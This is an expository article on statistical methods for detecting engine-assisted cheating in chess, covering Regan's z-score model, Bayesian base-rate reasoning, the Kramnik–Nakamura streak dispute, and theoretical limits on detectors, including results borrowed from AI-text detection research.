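Regan applies three main tests to the same games, two of which count how often the player's moves match the engine's. The move-matching test counts only the move the engine lists first. However, in 8–10% of positions, two or more moves tie for best by the engine's evaluation, and a player loses nothing by choosing one that is listed lower. The equal-value test therefore counts any of the tied moves as a match.

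The average scaled difference test measures how much value the player's moves lose. The expected loss in one position is the sum of each move's probability times its scaled gap, Σ*p*ⱼ*δ*ⱼ. The model averages this over all positions and compares it with the player's actual average loss. In the three-move example above, the expected loss is 0.035 for the 2700 player and about twice that, 0.071, for the 1600 player, although their match rates are close. This test can therefore detect differences in skill that move-matching largely misses.

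Regan converts all three results to z-scores. He reports that they are fairly independent, although they all come from the same moves.

### Screening before the full test

The full test takes hours of computing per game, so Regan screens tournaments with a faster one. The screening program counts engine matches and measures the average scaled difference, normally from turn 9 to turn 60. It compares each player with the average for their rating and reports a Raw Outlier Index. The index has the same scale as the number of heads in 100 coin tosses, with an expected value of 50 and a standard deviation of 5. A score of 65 is an "amber alert", 70 is "code orange" and 75 is red.

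Officials can have these scores within an hour of the games finishing. Regan suggests that they may dismiss a complaint about a player who scores under 60 unless there is more specific evidence, and investigate further if the score is higher. Screening also corrects for a common error in complaints. An engine may change its preferred move several times as it searches, and an accuser can count a match if it preferred the player's move at any point. The screening program runs the engine for a fixed amount of analysis and counts only its final choice. It also covers the whole game, so an accuser can't pick out only the most suspicious stretch.

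Screening compares players with broad averages and ignores the difficulty of their particular positions. In 2023 it gave a score of 75 to a player rated in the 1400s who had won only 4 points out of 9. Regan writes that when the full test follows up a high score, it most often finds that the player had unusually forcing or clear-cut positions. The model expects more matches with the engine's moves in such positions, so a player with a screening score above 65 often turns out to be in the normal range. Regan insists that only the full test is suitable for statistical judgements about a player.

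### The Intrinsic Performance Rating

The same model can also work backwards, from moves to a rating. An Intrinsic Performance Rating is an Elo-scale estimate of strength that depends on the quality of a player's moves and ignores the results of the games. Regan (2012), in *Intrinsic Ratings Compendium*, first finds the values of *s* and *c* that best fit the player's moves. He then calculates how much value a player with those parameters would lose on average in a fixed set of world championship positions. Using the same positions for everyone makes the results comparable. In the 2012 version, a straight line converts the average loss, *AE*, to a rating:

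Intrinsic Performance Rating = 3571 − 15413 × *AE*.

An average loss of 0.0689 gives a rating of about 2509. A player who never lost any value would be rated 3571.

Anatoly Karpov and Mikhail Tal tied for first place at Montreal in 1979, with 12 points each from 18 games. Karpov was rated 2705 and Tal 2615. Yet Tal had the highest match rate in the tournament, 61.6%, and Karpov had the lowest, 49.9%. An investigator who looked only at match rates might have suspected Tal and thought Karpov had played badly.

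Regan uses Tal and Karpov to show that the expected rate depends on the games a player gets. The model projected 56.8% for Tal and 51.0% for Karpov, so about half of the gap was predictable. In his 2024 analysis with a newer engine, Regan also found that Karpov had better sensitivity (*s* = 0.016, against Tal's 0.026), while Tal had better consistency (*c* = 0.365, against Karpov's 0.307).

That analysis gave Karpov an Intrinsic Performance Rating of 2625 ± 155 and Tal one of 2730 ± 185. Tal's estimate is 105 points higher, but the two ranges overlap from 2545 to 2780, so this doesn't show that he played better. For the whole tournament the estimate was 2575 ± 50, and the players' average Elo rating of 2621 falls within that range. The 2012 version, which used a different engine, gave a similar figure, 2588.

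These ranges are wide even though the 2012 analysis covered 4,732 moves by ten players, or about 470 each. A rating estimated from a single game would be far less certain.

### How Regan checked the model

Regan and Haworth first checked whether the model could reproduce how often real players match the engine. At a rating of 2700, it predicted 56.2% and the actual figure was 56.3%. At 1600, it predicted 44.0% and the actual figure was 42.9%. The two figures never differed by more than 1.5 percentage points across all the ratings and three periods they studied. The prediction was nearly always slightly too high, which makes honest players look a little less suspicious. However, they had fitted the model to these same games, so close agreement was expected.

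The current version of the model uses in-person games from 2010 to 2019, played at normal tournament speed by opponents with nearly equal ratings. To test it, Regan ran millions of trials on what he calls "Frankenstein Players", artificial players assembled at random from the records of real ones. Because their moves come from games presumed honest, their z-scores should follow a normal distribution. Regan used sets of 4, 9 and 16 games, and widened the model's standard deviations until high z-scores were no more common than in a normal distribution. For most rating levels, he estimates that the model's predictions have a relative error of about 4%.

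The trials test whether the model is "safe", meaning that honest players don't get high scores more often than chance allows. A test that gave every player a score of zero would also be safe, but it would never catch a cheater. Regan says he accepted a less sensitive model to keep it robust and easy to explain. He ran the trials himself using proprietary software, so they are hard for others to repeat.

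One case of confessed cheating provides a small check on whether the model responds to real help. In 2012 Cyril Marzolo confessed to supplying most of the moves in four of the nine games that the French grandmaster Sébastien Feller played at the 2010 Chess Olympiad. Regan analysed 71 moves from those four games. The model predicted that Feller would match the engine on 60.1% of them, and he matched it on 71.8%, a z-score of 2.2. The test of average loss gave a z-score of 3.4, and Feller's Intrinsic Performance Rating was 3240. In the other five games, he matched the engine less often than predicted, and his Intrinsic Performance Rating was 2547. The model clearly separated the two groups of games, but Regan already knew from the confession which games to compare.

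### Earlier criticism of engine matching

In a 2015 paper, David Barnes and Julio Hernandez-Castro studied how often honest games look like engine play. They summarise it in the University of Kent's *A UCI-based Chess Game Analyser*. They examined games in which they were confident that nobody had cheated and concluded that engine matching carries a serious risk of false positives. They also found it unsafe to treat the moves of a single game as evidence of cheating.

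In one of these games, played in 1889, Max Weiss left known opening play after six or seven moves and then made 26 perfect moves in a row, according to the chess blogger brabo's *Automatic detection of cheating* (2015). No chess engine existed at the time. Long perfect games are rare, but anyone who searches a large enough collection will find some.

Barnes and Hernandez-Castro used their own measure of play, the share of a player's moves that were as good as the engine's first choice, without adjusting for the player's rating or the difficulty of the positions. *Computer move?*, a review of chess cheating detection by the economics consultancy Oxera, says that they analysed 120,000 games from before 2005 and found that Regan's system would flag at least 92 players. The 92 cases are not a false-positive rate for Regan's model, because the researchers did not use it.

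Still, part of the criticism applies to any method that relies on an engine. Barnes and Hernandez-Castro found that a game's match figures change with how far ahead the engine searches. The figures can also change between two runs with identical settings if the engine splits the work among several processors. Regan's fixed settings keep an investigator from choosing the most damaging run, but they don't remove the uncertainty about which move is best.

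The 2026 paper *On the Effect of Cheating in Chess* repeats the warning against relying on engine agreement alone, and lists selection effects and repeated testing among the problems. Turk and Polson object to Regan's z-score itself. The score adjusts for the difficulty of each position but then adds everything up, so it ignores the order of the moves and the pattern of which positions the player got right. They propose a measure that accounts for order, but they tested it on simulated games, and it too had almost no power to detect slight assistance.

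### What the system takes as given

The method needs an accurate and current rating for each player. Children improve quickly, so their official ratings often lag behind their real strength. This lag became severe during the pandemic, when ratings were frozen while young players kept practising. Regan therefore estimates their true strength with a formula that adds 25 points a month for children under 12 and 15 points a month for most teenagers, with smaller increases above 2000. Players with adjusted ratings often make up more than half the field in large open tournaments.

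This problem gets worse with more data, and an honest but underrated player will eventually look like a cheat if investigators collect enough games. Suppose a child's rating is 300 points too low. Going by how match rates change between ratings of 1400 and 2800, the child will make about five more matches per 100 moves than the model predicts. That adds 1 to the z-score over 100 moves and 3 over 900 moves, because the extra matches increase ninefold while the standard deviation only triples.

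The method also needs many comparable decisions. Regan is comfortable using the bell curve with 50 moves, but prefers at least 100 for screening, which usually means four games. Estimating strength with any precision takes hundreds, as the Montreal figures show. Investigators also can't choose those moves freely. Regan found that at the 2024 Candidates tournaments, where the average rating was 2627, moves made within five seconds were of well over 3000 quality, while those that took at least ten minutes were only at about a 2200 level. Players move quickly when the right move is easy to see and think longest when they are in difficulty. The model is supposed to allow for difficulty but evidently does so only partly, so an investigator who looked only at the quick moves could make an honest player seem superhuman.

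Finally, the method needs a reference engine stronger than anyone it is used to judge. Regan and Haworth wanted one that was "relatively omniscient" compared with human players, but at the settings they used in 2011, their engine's estimated strength was only 2650–2700, below the best humans. If a world champion found a better move than such an engine, the model would count it as a mistake. Such misjudgments are much rarer with today's engines. The model uses almost no information about chess beyond the engine's values, so it can assess a player's decisions only as well as the engine can value the alternatives.

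## From an unlikely score to a probability of cheating

The probability that a player is innocent depends on their z-score, how common cheating is, and how many cheaters score that high. About one honest performance in 94,000 reaches a z-score of 4.25, but the chance that a player with that score is innocent could be one in 1,000 or better than even, depending on the other two factors.

Statisticians call the confusion of these two probabilities the prosecutor's fallacy. *Kramnik vs Nakamura* (Maharaj, Polson and Sokolov, 2024) gives the example of Sally Clark, a British solicitor wrongly convicted of murdering her two children. The prosecution put the chance of two children dying naturally at 1 in 73 million, wrongly assuming that the deaths were independent. Even a correct figure would have meant little on its own, because mothers who murder two children are also extremely rare, and the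 jury needed to compare the two explanations.

### Bayes' rule with chess figures

Suppose 100,000 people play online and 1% of them cheat. About one of the 99,000 honest players will reach a score of 4.25 by luck. If all 1,000 cheaters reach it too, officials will flag about 1,001 players, one of them innocent.

Bayes' rule does this calculation for any set of figures:

odds of cheating after the score = odds of cheating before it × (chance that a cheater scores this high / chance that an honest player does).

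With a base rate of 1%, the odds of cheating before considering the score are 1 to 99. If every cheater reaches 4.25, the fraction in brackets is about 94,000, so the odds after considering the score are 94,000/99, or about 950 to 1.

FIDE's *Fair Play Regulations* (2024) presume cheating when an online score is above 4.25, and they give nearly the same figure, about 1,000 to 1. FIDE treats 99% to 99.9% confidence (odds of 99 to 1 up to 999 to 1) as enough for "comfortable satisfaction", a standard of proof in sports law between "more likely than not" and "beyond reasonable doubt".

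Cheating is much rarer in person, where Regan puts the base rate at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 5,000, compared with 1–2% online. Only about one honest performance in 31,600 reaches a z-score of 4, but at a base rate of 1 in 10,000, that score gives odds of only about 3 to 1 that the player cheated. FIDE therefore sets the in-person threshold at 5.00, which about one honest performance in 3.5 million reaches.

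| Setting, threshold and base rate | Odds of cheating if every cheater reaches the threshold | Odds if one cheater in ten does |
|---|---|---|
| Online, 4.25, 1% | 950 to 1 | 95 to 1 |
| Online, 4.25, 2% | 1,900 to 1 | 190 to 1 |
| In person, 5.00, 1 in 10,000 | 350 to 1 | 35 to 1 |
| In person, 5.00, 1 in 5,000 | 700 to 1 | 70 to 1 |

The regulations do not state what share of cheaters reach the threshold. For the odds that a flagged online player cheated to be 1,000 to 1, nearly all cheaters must reach it if 1% of players cheat, or about half if 2% do. If only a tenth of cheaters reach it, three of the four results fall below 99 to 1. At odds of 35 to 1, one in 36 flagged players would be innocent.

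Regan argues that a less sensitive test does not weaken the odds that a flagged player cheated, but the calibration he reports implies that it does. He imagines 30,000 online players, of whom 2% cheat, and a threshold score of 4, which about 600 cheaters and one honest player reach. If the test catches only a tenth of the cheaters, 60 remain. Regan reasons that the honest player's chance of reaching the threshold also falls to a tenth, so the odds stay at 600 to 1. That would be right if the test had become less sensitive by lowering everyone's scores. But Regan calibrated his model so that honest players reach 4 no more often than the bell curve predicts, and they do not reach it less often when cheaters are less blatant. Unless the calibration is much more cautious than he reports, about one honest player still reaches the threshold, and the odds drop to about 60 to 1.

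The odds in the table are also averages over everyone at or above the threshold, so they overstate the case against a player who only just reaches it. Suppose cheaters' z-scores form a bell curve centred on 4.25, with the same spread as honest players' scores. A score of exactly 4.25 is then about 8,400 times as likely for a cheater as for an honest player. At a base rate of 1%, the odds that a player with that score cheated are about 84 to 1, and centring the curve anywhere else would lower them.

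### How common cheating is

Data from Chess.com, the largest chess site, give some support to the online base rate. The site runs a series of tournaments called Titled Tuesday for grandmasters and other titled players. For the *Chess.com Fair Play Report* (2024), its staff simulated hundreds of thousands of past games to see how many players would outperform expectations by luck. They subtracted that number from the number of players who did outperform expectations, then divided the difference by the number of participants. The estimated cheating rate was almost always below 2%. In the year to March 2024, the site closed the accounts of 1.1% of participants for cheating in these events.

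Regan checked the moves instead of the results. In *Evidence against widespread cheating in Titled Tuesday competitions*, he reports that the lower-rated players in these games had an average screening index no higher than the 50 expected of honest players. This is good evidence against mass cheating, although a few cheaters would barely raise the average.

Both methods detect cheating by its effect on performance, so both can miss slight help. This makes the 1,000 to 1 figure more defensible than it first appears. If the base rate leaves out cheaters whose play does not stand out, a larger share of the cheaters it counts will reach the threshold. Anyone who includes the less visible cheaters in the base rate has to assume that a smaller share reach the threshold.

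*Cheating and Doping in Chess* (Schu and Haller, 2025) surveyed 1,924 German club players and found far more cheating in person than Regan estimates. To protect individuals, the survey had each respondent think of someone's birthday, and the date determined whether they answered a harmless question or the one about cheating. The researchers could estimate the overall rate without knowing which question anyone answered. They estimated that 7.1% had cheated in person in the previous 12 months (95% confidence interval 4.3% to 9.8%), and that 6.2% had cheated online.

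The survey's in-person estimate is about 700 times Regan's lower figure. But the survey covered a whole year and asked about any unauthorised source of information, which could include a tip from a friend, and the players who took part were volunteers. Regan finds that screening scores from large in-person events follow the bell curve, which would be surprising if 7% of players were getting substantial engine help. However, he developed the scoring formulas on in-person games, so the fit is partly a result of how he made them. If the survey is roughly right, most in-person cheating has little effect on the scores, so adding it to the base rate would not make a high score much stronger evidence of cheating.

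### Searching many players

Regan counts nearly 100,000 player entries a year in FIDE events with prizes. If everyone played honestly, about three entries a year would still reach a z-score of 4, and about one would reach 4.25. A score of 5 would occur roughly once in 35 years.

Anyone who searches all the tournament games published in a week should expect to find a thousand-to-one result by chance. Regan (2013) made this point in *The Crown Game Affair* about a week with 1,010 players, and he therefore gave such results weight only when there was independent evidence against the player. A million-to-one result should turn up by chance only about once in 20 years of weekly searches.

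These frequencies apply only if honest scores follow the bell curve. Very high screening indexes are probably more common among honest players than the curve implies, because screening ignores the difficulty of the positions. The 1400-rated player who had an index of 75 but scored only 4 out of 9 may be one of these honest players. An official who applied Bayes' rule directly to that index, which is five standard deviations above average, would greatly overstate the odds of cheating.

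Searching more players does not by itself change the odds that a flagged player cheated, because doubling the number of players doubles both the honest players and the cheaters above the threshold. The mistake is to pick the most unusual result and then treat that player as if there had been a separate reason for suspicion.

Suppose an arbiter finds a phone on a player during a game, and officials judge from this alone that the chance of cheating is one in ten. One honest player in 161 reaches a z-score of 2.5. If this player does too, the odds of cheating, which were 1 to 9, rise to as much as 18 to 1. If no phone is found and 1 player in 10,000 cheats, the same score leaves odds of at least 60 to 1 that the player is honest. FIDE accordingly allows a score of 2.50 or higher to support a case only when there is other evidence.

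The other evidence has to be relevant, and investigators can't keep searching until something fits. Regan contrasts green sneakers, which have nothing to do with cheating, with a heavy sweater worn in hot June weather. An honest player has a 1 in 2,000 chance of reaching a z-score of 3.29, so if ten players a year wear such a sweater, an honest one will reach that score about once in 200 years. But an investigator with a list of ten equally rare oddities would find an honest player with that score and one of the oddities about once in 20 years.

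### Nakamura's 46 games

In November 2023 Vladimir Kramnik, world champion from 2000 to 2007, argued that a run of online games by Hikaru Nakamura, a five-time United States champion, was so improbable that it was suspicious. Nakamura had scored 45.5 points in 46 games on Chess.com, with three minutes per player. Kramnik published a table that gave the streak a performance rating of 3627, well above Nakamura's rating of about 3300. Nakamura replied that Kramnik had picked 46 games out of more than 3,500.

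Chess.com's chief executive asked Jeffrey Rosenthal, a statistician at the University of Toronto, to investigate. The company supplied the data but did not pay him. In *Probabilities of Streaks in Online Chess* (2024), Rosenthal examined all 57,421 games that Nakamura played on the site since 2014. He estimated the chance of a win or a draw in each game from the two players' ratings, after adjusting the Elo formula slightly to fit the results of seven top players. After allowing for the ratings, Rosenthal found almost no correlation between Nakamura's results in successive games, so he could multiply the probabilities.

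Rosenthal put the chance of doing so well in those particular 46 games at about 1 in 830. But 57,421 games contain 1,248 separate blocks of 46. If each block had a 1-in-830 chance, the probability of at least one such streak would be about 78%. A long streak is also not necessarily unlikely. Nakamura's longest lasted 121 games and had a chance of about 1 in 9, because his opponents' average rating was only 1579.

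Rosenthal then simulated Nakamura's whole record 100 times. The least likely real streak was a run of 41 games in 2020, with a probability of 1 in 11,571. A less likely streak occurred in 43 of the simulations. Kramnik objected that Rosenthal had mixed games with different time limits. Rosenthal repeated the analysis using only games with the most common time limit, which included the disputed 46 games, and 29 of 100 simulations still produced a less likely streak.

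This answers the claim that the streaks were too improbable, but it does not prove that Nakamura played every game unaided. Rosenthal took the Chess.com ratings as given, and he points out that someone who cheated consistently could have the same record as a stronger honest player.

Maharaj and colleagues tried to calculate the probability of cheating directly. They took a base rate of cheating of 1 in 10,000 from a remark by the former world champion Viswanathan Anand, and assumed that Nakamura would certainly have produced the streak if he had cheated. If he had played honestly, they estimated from his average rating advantage of 366 points over his opponents that he had a 0.8916 chance of winning each game and a 0.0286 chance of winning 45 games out of 46. This gave odds of innocence of 10,000 × 0.0286 = 286 to 1, or a probability of about 99.6%.

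Most of this confidence comes from the base rate. With a rate of 1 in 500, Maharaj and colleagues get a 93.5% probability that Nakamura played fairly, but with the 1% that Regan uses for online chess, the same calculation gives only 74%. They argue that the rate should be lower for top players, who have more to lose from being caught, but Anand's figure was a personal estimate. They are also generous in estimating how likely an honest player would be to produce the streak. They treated the expected score as the chance of winning, although part of it comes from draws, and they allowed the one game Nakamura did not win to be a loss. Their probability is about 24 times as high as Rosenthal's. However, they also assumed that a cheater would be certain to produce the streak, which counts against Nakamura.

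Maharaj and colleagues also dismissed Nakamura's complaint about cherry-picking. They cited the likelihood principle, which holds that all the evidence in a set of data lies in how probable each hypothesis makes that data. An analyst's reason for stopping data collection therefore does not matter. *A Chess Scandal Revisited*, a post on the statistics blog Bayesian Spectacles, objects that the principle allows an analyst to ignore games that were never played, but not real games left out because they looked less suspicious.

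Correcting for how the streak was selected changes the probability of cheating far more than any dispute over the base rate. With a base rate of 1% and Rosenthal's figure of 1 in 830, the formula Maharaj and colleagues used would give an 89% probability of cheating. But the streak was picked out of Nakamura's whole record, so the relevant evidence is that a streak this unlikely occurred somewhere in it. An honest player with his ratings and opponents would have about a 78% chance of producing one, and a cheater would have at most a 100% chance. The streak therefore raises the probability of cheating from 1% to no more than about 1.3%.

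Kramnik replied to the blog that he had identified several streaks. Bayesian Spectacles' *A Chess Scandal Revisited II* agrees that it was odd for Maharaj and colleagues to analyse only one, but compares collecting streaks to tossing a fair coin and keeping only the runs of five or more tails. Each run is unlikely on its own, but such runs are bound to occur if the coin is tossed enough times. Nakamura had ten streaks of at least 30 games, each with a probability below 1 in 500, compared with an average of 9.25 in Rosenthal's simulated records.

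Kramnik later defended the selection itself. According to World Chess' *Vladimir Kramnik Publishes Part Two Of His Fair Play Detection Methodology*, he argues that standard analysis assumes clean data, whereas any chess game might be unfair, so investigators have to isolate suspicious stretches. World Chess reports that FIDE's ethics commission ruled against him over his public accusations without considering this method. He is right that a career average can hide a short period of cheating, but an investigator who isolates one stretch still has to allow for all the others that could have looked suspicious. One way is to test the suspicion on games outside the streak. Another, which Bayesian Spectacles endorses, is to use a model that allows for a burst of stronger play at an unknown time and spreads its prior probability over every possible period.

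Even a correct analysis of wins and losses could reveal little about whether Nakamura cheated. The Elo formula gives him an expected score of about 41 points from 46 games against opponents rated 366 points lower. Using an engine to win every game would add only five more.

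## How much help goes undetected

The odds that a flagged player cheated depend partly on what share of cheaters reach the threshold, which depends on how much help they take. A player who uses an engine for only a move or two per game barely changes the totals investigators count, but may still gain a lot.

### What one or two moves are worth

*How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (Keren, 2026) measured the value of slight help by having the engine Stockfish play against itself. Both sides played at a strength of 1500, about the level of a player past the beginner stage. A helper with a strength of 3190 watched each game and could replace a few of White's moves with its own. Keren averaged the scores from a million games for each version of the experiment, counting a win as 1 and a draw as 0.5.

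Without help, White scored an average of 0.515, slightly more than half because White moves first. One helper move at a random point made no useful difference (0.512), and five at random points raised the average to only 0.585. One well-timed move raised it to 0.705, and two raised it to 0.822. Under the Elo formula, these gains equal about 140 and 255 rating points. Four moves, chosen by a simpler method, raised the average to 0.907.

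People would probably gain less than the engines did, because they more often waste a good position. Keren compared the engines with people rated 1500–1520 on the chess site Lichess. From positions at move 30 that were expected to yield 0.75 points on average, the engines scored 0.81 and the people 0.64. The gap averaged about 0.08 over all the positions compared, so Keren lowers the estimated score with one well-chosen move from 0.71 to 0.63, which is still a gain of about 80 rating points. The correction is crude, because the gap ranged from 0.02 to 0.17 depending on the position.

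The experiment also covers only one level of play. A grandmaster makes fewer mistakes for a helper to correct, but is much better at winning from a good position. Keren's games do not test the claim in the Los Angeles Times that a move or two is enough for some top players, though it may well be right.

Cheating can also make a person's own moves worse. David Smerdon, a grandmaster and economist at the University of Queensland, ran a private online tournament with eight players and secretly sent some of them engine suggestions. The suggested moves improved their play, but the moves they chose themselves were worse than usual, according to PedroPinhata in *People Overestimate Their Ability To Catch Cheaters, Chess Grandmaster And Researcher Reveals*. Smerdon thought they were distracted and felt a bit guilty. Eight players are too few to show how large this effect is, and Smerdon accepts that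 practised cheaters may get better at it.

Players were not very good at noticing when their opponents had engine help. In *The Intricacies of Detecting Chess Cheaters*, von Hippel explains that players earned money for correct accusations and lost it for false ones. They were right 69% of the time. They were no more suspicious of opponents who had played more engine moves. The best predictor of an accusation was how many blunders the accuser had made.

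Smerdon and von Hippel then showed games from the tournament to thousands of chess players, along with graphs of the engine's evaluation and the time spent on each move. More than 4,000 people with verified ratings judged seven games each, and their judgments were correct about 54% of the time. The figure was 58% for those with more than ten years' experience. Fabiano Caruana, one of the world's strongest grandmasters, judged three of seven games correctly.

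### How many moves a test needs

A statistical test can do better than this if it has enough moves. Suppose a player copies a fraction *f* of their moves from an engine, and that every copied move matches the investigator's engine. The player finds the engine's move unaided with probability *p*, so the overall match rate is

*f* + (1 − *f*)*p* = *p* + *f*(1 − *p*).

Over *n* moves, copying therefore adds *nf*(1 − *p*) matches on average. The standard deviation for an honest player is √(*np*(1 − *p*)). Dividing the first by the second gives the cheater's average z-score:

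*z* = *f*√(*n*(1 − *p*)/*p*).

Solving for *n* gives the number of moves at which the average cheater of this kind reaches a threshold *z*:

*n* = *z*²*p* / (*f*²(1 − *p*)).

The table uses *p* = 0.5, which is about right for a player rated 2100. It also uses FIDE's thresholds, which are 2.5 for cases with other evidence, 4.25 for online play and 5 for play in person.

| Share of moves copied | Moves needed for *z* = 2.5 | For *z* = 4.25 | For *z* = 5 |
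|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25 | 72 | 100 |
| 20% | 156 | 452 | 625 |
| 5% | 2,500 | 7,225 | 10,000 |

Because *f* is squared, an investigator needs four times as many moves when the share of copied moves is halved. A game provides about 25 usable moves, so the last column comes to 4, 25 and 400 games. If a player copies one move per game, or 4% of the moves, an investigator would need 625 games. A nine-round tournament has about 225 usable moves, so a player would have to copy about a third of them to reach a score of 5.

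Stronger players are harder to test because their own moves match the engine's more often. A player who copies 20% of their moves needs about 420 moves to reach a threshold of 5 if they match the engine 40% of the time unaided, and about 980 if they match it 61% of the time, as the world's best players do.

The formula underestimates how many moves it takes to catch a cheater. It gives the number at which a cheater's *average* score reaches the threshold, so about half of such cheaters would still fall short. Catching 90% of them takes nearly 60% more moves. The formula also treats moves as independent. Regan lowers his z-scores by 10–15% because they are not, and making up for that reduction takes another 23–38% more moves.

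Copied moves do not always match the investigator's engine. In the four games named in his accomplice's confession, Sébastien Feller's match rate was 71.8%, compared with the 60.1% predicted without help. If he had copied half of his moves and all of those had matched, the rate would have been about 80%. The accomplice may have used a different engine or different settings.

The formula, however, assumes that a player copies moves of average difficulty, and a move the player would never have found adds more to the score than the formula predicts. Even so, two such moves in each of nine games would add only 18 matches, giving an average z-score of about 2.5. Regan also tests how much value a player's moves lose, which can reveal help that match counts understate, as it did for Feller.

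The formula's most serious problem is that it treats the honest match rate as known. Copying 5% of moves raises a 50% match rate by only 2.5 percentage points. Regan puts the relative error of his model's predictions at about 4%, or 2 points on a rate of 50%. As with an underrated child, this error builds up over many games. An honest player with a true rate of 52% and a predicted rate of 50% would average a z-score of 4 over 10,000 moves. So the 10,000 moves in the table would not be enough to accuse anyone of copying one move in 20 unless the investigator could predict that person's honest play much more accurately.

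In his 2024 slides, Regan writes "Can improve?" beside the question of whether the model is sensitive. He also lists better measurement of difficulty and the use of players' thinking times as work still to do.

### Looking at when the good moves come

A player's total number of engine matches can be normal even when the pattern of matches is odd. Imagine 20 easy positions, in which a player has an 80% chance of matching the engine, and 20 hard ones, in which the chance is 20%. An honest player would average 16 matches in the easy positions and 4 in the hard ones, for a total of 20. A second player who gets 10 of each also totals 20, so both have a z-score of zero, although the second found far more of the hard moves than expected and missed many easy ones. Something like this could happen without any plan if help improves a few difficult moves and the player's other moves get worse, as Smerdon's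 distracted players suggest.

Turk and Polson try to use this lost information. Their test records the difficulty of each position, *c*, and the quality of the move played in it, *q*, and combines them in order:

*A* = ½ Σ(*c*ₜ₋₁*q*ₜ − *c*ₜ*q*ₜ₋₁).

Here *t* is the move number. An honest player tends to play worse when positions get harder. The two products then cancel out on average, and *A* is close to zero. If good moves tend to come just after difficult positions, the first product is larger and *A* is positive. In one of Turk and Polson's simulations, *A* averaged −0.01 in honest games and 0.21 in games with moderate help, with a standard deviation of about 0.4 in both. The two groups overlap heavily, so a single game provides little evidence and the test has to combine many games.

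Combining games brings back the problem of repeated testing. An official who calculates a z-score after every game, and stops as soon as it passes a fixed threshold, gives an honest player many chances to be flagged. With no limit on the number of games, a false alarm would eventually be certain.

Turk and Polson avoid this with e-values, which work like winnings from a bet against the player's honesty. They first compare each new game with 800 simulated honest games and calculate a p-value, the chance that an honest game would look at least as unusual. They then convert it into a multiplier, the e-value, using a formula chosen so that the multiplier averages no more than 1 for an honest player. A p-value of 0.01 gives a multiplier of about 4.45, and an ordinary p-value of 0.5 gives 0.64. The running product of these multipliers is called an e-process:

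*E*ₙ = *e*₁ × *e*₂ × … × *e*ₙ.

A gambler who starts with one dollar and never gets better than fair odds has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever reaching 100 dollars. This is Ville's inequality, and it holds however long the gambler plays. So if *α* is the acceptable risk of a false alarm, officials can check the product after every game and flag the player when it reaches 1/*α*. With *α* = 0.01, the threshold is 100. In one simulated match with strong help, the product had reached only 9.7 after nine games. The tenth game was so unusual that it multiplied the product by nearly 18, taking it past 100.

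The time this takes depends on *c*, which here stands for the average logarithm of the multiplier per game (not difficulty). Since logarithms turn multiplication into addition, the product should reach the threshold after about

log(1/*α*)/*c* games.

For strong help, *c* was 0.313, which gives log(100)/0.313, or 14.7 games. The median in the simulations was 14. For moderate help, *c* was 0.029, which gives about 158 games. For honest players, *c* was negative, so the product usually shrank, and none of 400 honest matches set off an alarm.

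Turk and Polson also varied the number of assisted moves. Each simulated match had 40 games of 40 moves each. The test had almost no power (chance of catching a cheater) when the player had help with five or fewer moves per game. Power was 0.15 with eight assisted moves, 0.79 with twelve and 1.00 with twenty.

They present this as a limit on any method that judges move quality, which seems too strong. Over a match of 40 such games, or 1,600 moves, copying five moves in every 40 would give an average z-score of 5 by the formula above, if the copied moves really added to the player's total. Turk and Polson designed their test to respond to timing, so it is mostly insensitive to such additions. Its weak results for five assisted moves, even with a much looser false-alarm limit than FIDE's, therefore apply to only one kind of evidence.

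Their own comparison of detectors supports using both kinds. They scored each detector by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen assisted game above a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. When simulated players had a little help on every move, a detector based on totals scored 1.00 and the timing test scored 0.59. When the help changed only the timing, not the totals, the totals detector scored 0.49 and the timing test scored 0.95. A detector that combined the two scored 0.99 in the first case and 0.94 in the second.

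All of these games are synthetic. Turk and Polson generated lists of difficulty and quality scores from equations, without chess positions or human players. They also programmed the assisted players to make their best moves one turn after a hard position, the delay that *A* measures. A real player who asks an engine about a hard position would normally play its answer in that position. The simulations show that the mathematics works when cheating has this form, but they give no reliable detection rate for people. Turk and Polson say the next step is to test the method on real games with known cases of assistance.

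The guarantee against false alarms also depends on the honest comparison games. If a player has improved or changed openings since those games, the multipliers may average more than 1 without any cheating, and Ville's inequality no longer limits the chance of a false alarm. The error would then build up as each game is checked, just as it does over a large sample when a rating is outdated.

### A limit on every detector

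Better statistics can improve detection only to a limited extent when honest and assisted work look alike. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) prove a limit that applies to any detector. The limit depends on total variation, the largest difference between two sources in the probability of the same event. It is 0 if the sources behave identically and 1 if their outputs never overlap. For example, if an honest player matches the engine on 50% of moves and a player with some help matches on 60%, the total variation in whether a single move matches is 0.10.

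A detector's chance of catching assisted work can exceed its false-alarm rate by at most the total variation, *TV*. With a total variation of 0.10, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of honest work can catch no more than 11% of assisted work. Averaging over all possible false-alarm rates gives Sadasivan and colleagues' bound:

AUROC ≤ ½ + *TV* − *TV*²/2.

If the total variation distance between the distributions of assisted and honest work is 0.10, no detector can have an AUROC above 0.595, where 0.5 is chance. At a distance of 0.20, the limit is 0.68. Catching 90% of assisted work while flagging only 1% of honest work requires a distance of at least 0.89.

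The theorem doesn't establish how close human and AI output are. Sadasivan and colleagues argued that the two would converge as models improved, and found that larger versions of GPT-2, an early language model, came closer to human text. But many current models still write recognisably. In the test by Saha and colleagues, Pangram's detector caught 98.3% of the fully AI-written peer reviews with no false alarms on the human ones, so by the same inequality the total variation between those two sets of reviews was at least 0.98. Detection is harder in chess because a detector has hundreds of words to work with in a whole review but only one choice in a single move, and an honest player would often have made the same one.

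More samples can make up for a small difference. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, point out that investigators often have many pieces of work from one source. If the total variation for one piece is *δ*, they find that the number of independent pieces needed to reach an AUROC of *ε* grows in proportion to

(1/*δ*²) × log(1/(1 − *ε*)).

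A difference half as large therefore needs four times as many samples. The chess formula has the same form, because *f*(1 − *p*) is the total variation between the match records of an honest player and one who copies a fraction *f* of their moves. In one experiment by Chakraborty and colleagues, a simple classifier's AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.97 when it was given two passages from the same source instead of one.

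Each of those passages came entirely from a person or entirely from a machine. If someone uses AI for only a fraction *f* of their work and investigators don't know which part, the total variation shrinks to *f* times its former size, and the number of samples needed rises by a factor of 1/*f*². Chakraborty and colleagues also find that related samples provide less evidence than independent ones. Their best possible detector uses the exact distributions of honest and AI work, which a real investigator has to estimate. If the two distributions are identical, no number of samples can distinguish them.

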